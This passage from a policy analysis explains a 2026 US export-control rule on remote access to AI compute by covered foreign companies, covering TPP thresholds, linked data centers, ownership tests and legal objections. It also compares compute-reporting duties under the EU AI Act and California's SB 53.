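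That is a low threshold compared with those for training runs. At the useful speed in the earlier illustration, 758 H100s would take a little over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to perform 10^26. The threshold is close to the roughly 900 H100s at which Seferis and Fist's procedure marks a customer for inspection, and it has a similar effect. Each 7,200-chip share in the illustration is about 114 million TPP, more than nine times the threshold. If the developer were a covered company and the four data centers were outside the United States, each share would exceed the threshold by itself, and nobody would have to link them.

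TPP measures capacity, so the length of a rental does not affect the sum. The rule therefore does not measure how much training a customer has done, and it does not require operators to keep a running total across jobs.

### Counting after the chips arrive

Operators must keep counting after the sale. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", for which the operator needs a license even if the chips never move. For example, if a data center in Malaysia rents 700 H100s to a Chinese company and later agrees to rent it another 58, the operator crosses the threshold.

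WilmerHale points out that this applies to whoever possesses the hardware, even an operator that had no part in importing it, and that data centers run by US companies abroad are not exempt. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier that ships chips without a license must also warn the recipient that it needs permission to switch to a restricted use later.

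Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) calculates that operators already providing covered companies with a "significant volume of compute power" must have a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after publication. Applying by then is not enough. The rule does not define "significant volume". WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million threshold, which is the most natural reading, but an operator just below it cannot be certain.

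Computing power that covered companies use only for commercial recommender systems does not require a license, provided the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. These systems rank or suggest products and content, and the exception excludes any system that generates new content. An operator relying on the exception has to know what its customer's jobs do. Chip measurements can often distinguish training from other work, but that would not be enough here, because recommender systems are trained too. The operator would probably depend on the customer's word, perhaps backed by a contract or an inspection.

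### Linked data centers

An operator must add up the chips that covered companies can use at one data center or across "linked data centers". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's summary, these are facilities joined by physical or digital networks that let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. BIS includes digital links, so the sites need no private cable between them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes linked data centers as separate sites that work as a single pooled resource.

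Two regions of one cloud company will often fit this description. If a Chinese customer rents 400 H100s in each of two linked regions, the operator has to count all 800, or about 12.7 million TPP. Because the rule depends on the link between the buildings, the operator does not have to resolve the difficult question of whether the jobs belong to the same run. It does not have to show that the two groups of chips exchange updates, or even that both are training.

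This makes counting easier but also combines unrelated work. If a customer trains a language model in one region and runs weather forecasts in another, both would count toward the total. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies with several sites to consider serving covered customers on separate capacity. That might make the total easier to measure, but the operator would still have to show that the sites do not function as one.

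### Owners and customers further down the chain

The ultimate-parent test covers subsidiaries even if they are headquartered in a different country from their parent. If Alder, the invented parent company in the ownership example, had its headquarters in China, its subsidiary Cedar would be covered wherever Cedar was based. Dogwood is a harder case because Alder holds only 40% of its shares but appoints most of its directors. BIS expects data centers to check for direct or indirect "ownership or control", and Holland & Knight takes this to mean that BIS reads "ultimate parent" broadly, to include control. If that is right, checking only for majority ownership would be inadequate.

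BIS also extends the rule to computing power that a covered company obtains indirectly. BIS says in the explanation published with the rule that this covers customers from other countries that train models for a covered company, take part in such training, or provide models to the company. An operator that rents 21,600 chips to a reseller therefore needs to know who uses the chips, as well as who the reseller and its owners are. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that operators' existing contracts may not give them the right to ask.

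Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, reportedly had Alibaba as a major customer. Under the new rule, an operator in Megaspeed's position would need a license to supply Alibaba with more than 12 million TPP, regardless of who owned the operator.

It is less clear how to count a customer that serves many companies on the same chips. A Japanese developer might rent 2,000 H100s to run a chatbot and have one small client in China. The operator would be far above the threshold if all 2,000 chips counted, but might be far below it if only the Chinese client's share did. The operator usually cannot see how the developer divides its capacity among its own customers.

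### When a data center will not answer

A supplier can be liable only if it has "knowledge", which in US export law includes awareness of a high probability. This rule alone would give suppliers a reason not to ask who rents the chips, so BIS expects them to obtain information about the data center's KYC checks and be able to produce it. If the data center refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS treats this as a red flag and presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier must then resolve the doubt or obtain a license before shipping.

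Missing information counts against the supplier here, whereas it leaves the score unchanged when a provider compares account records. This gives data centers that want more chips a strong reason to find out who their customers are. But it works only if the answers are accurate. A data center can pass on a customer's false statement in good faith, and its ownership checks would not reveal what the customer rents from a competitor.

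BIS will see covered customers and their totals only when someone applies for a license, claims the recommender exception or has to answer questions in an investigation. A separate part of the rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. It exempts recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports with detailed product information. Those reports can help BIS track the hardware, but they do not serve as a register of who rents it.

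### What the rule leaves open

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule is unclear on whether an operator must add together the computing power it provides to separate covered customers. The threshold applies to access by "companies", and the plural favors adding all the customers' computing power together. WilmerHale's summary also reads that way. But the rule's stated purpose is to keep companies from training advanced models, which favors counting customers separately, because ten unrelated customers with 80 H100s each cannot train one large model unless they cooperate.

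On the broader reading, the operator would count all its Chinese customers, so it would not have to establish common control among them. It would have to work out which of them belong to the same group only on the narrower reading.

Computing power from unrelated operators raises a harder problem. The examples below use H100s in data centers outside the United States:

| Who uses the chips | Aggregate TPP | Above the threshold? |
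|---|---|---|
| One covered company, 800 chips at one site | 12.7 million | Yes |
| One covered company, 400 chips at each of two linked sites | 12.7 million | Yes |
| Two unrelated covered companies, 400 chips each at one site | 6.3 million each, 12.7 million together | Disputed |
| One covered company, 400 chips from each of two unrelated operators | 6.3 million each, 12.7 million together | Only if the operators' sites count as linked |

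In the last case, the answer depends on what "linked" means when the customer makes the connection. An ordinary internet connection cannot be enough, because nearly all data centers have one and the limit to linked sites would have no effect. Rival operators do not normally balance workloads or share resources. A customer running a parallel split makes the operators' sites work on one task, but the customer arranges this itself, possibly without either operator knowing. A sequential split fits the definition even less well, since the sites need to exchange only one checkpoint. The law firms' analyses do not resolve these cases.

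Even if BIS decided that such sites were linked, each operator would know only about its own half. A supplier or operator with no reason to suspect the rest would lack the "knowledge" that liability depends on. The rule contains no system for pooling operators' totals.

The National Law Review also reads the rule as excluding data centers in the United States, because chips that stay in the country have not been exported. The 2024 proposal would have covered foreign customers of those data centers. Without it, a Chinese company's subsidiary could rent 7,200 chips from a US data center, and neither rule would require the provider to report the training.

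### A second test based on half the data center

BIS also used the new rule to reinterpret a control from October 2023 on chips exported "for" companies with headquarters in China and similar countries. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now says this always included chips for a data center where such a company was the main remote user, with more than 50% of the total compute. The two tests can give opposite answers:

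| H100s in the data center | H100s used by one covered company | Over 12 million TPP? | Over half the compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,000 | Yes (31.7 million) | No (20%) |
| 600 | 400 | No (6.3 million) | Yes (67%) |
| 1,000 | 800 | Yes (12.7 million) | Yes (80%) |

An operator therefore has to know each covered company's share of the site as well as its number of chips. A small data center below the new threshold may still come under the older control. BIS advises companies to voluntarily disclose violations of that control, so some may have to reconstruct customer totals from as far back as 2023.

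### Legal and practical objections

Lawyers have questioned whether BIS has the authority to regulate remote access. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), recalls that BIS said in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export rules. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it this authority, which Congress has not passed. An operator could argue that BIS's support for the bill implies it did not already have the authority.

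BIS answers that it controls the chips and what people use them for. That argument is strongest when a supplier ships new chips to a data center it knows will serve a covered company, and weaker when the chips are already in place and the operator merely accepts another customer.

The reinterpretation of the 2023 control has drawn sharper criticism. The National Law Review describes it as retroactive, because many companies had understood that they could lawfully rent out chips this way. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements significant but contestable.

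The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects the rule to be onerous because operators have to measure TPP across their whole customer base and follow it through intermediaries. WilmerHale considers the threshold notably low. It is less than half the 26.9 million TPP per customer per year that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which never took effect, would have let companies export without a license. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key issues for companies to consider commenting on.

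The rule's authorship is also unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it, which makes later changes harder to predict.

BIS does not appear to have amended the rule since publication. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), dated December 3, describes the same threshold and duties. Comments are due by January 19, 2027, less than a month before existing operators need their licenses, so a clarification may come too late to help them.

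### Rules that make the developer count

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 avoid most of these counting problems by adding up compute for each model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. That total includes the main training run, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

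California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish information about a new model before releasing it and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including the revenue of companies under common control, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law does not require developers to report the compute total to the state.

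An honest developer can calculate that total without linking any accounts, because it knows which jobs contributed to the model and can add up their compute or use the parameter-based formula. For the run in the illustration, the total is about 10^26 FLOP whether the developer used one provider or four. That is ten times the EU threshold, and so close to California's that the developer would need a more careful count. Separate models have separate totals even if they were trained in the same account, which removes the main cause of false links.

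When a training run has several owners, account and ownership records alone are not enough to determine who is responsible as the developer. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the coordinator is usually responsible when a consortium builds a model. A company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

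A developer that wants to hide a run can report a smaller number or nothing. Concealment is risky because both laws allow fines, SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers and violations, and the Commission can demand documents. But an investigator needs a reason to ask for them, and neither law regularly supplies the authorities with cloud providers' records to check a developer's figure against.

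The developer in the illustration could claim that its model took 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of the true amount. A regulator that obtained the records of only one of the four providers would find about 7,200 chips running for 100 days, which matches the false claim.
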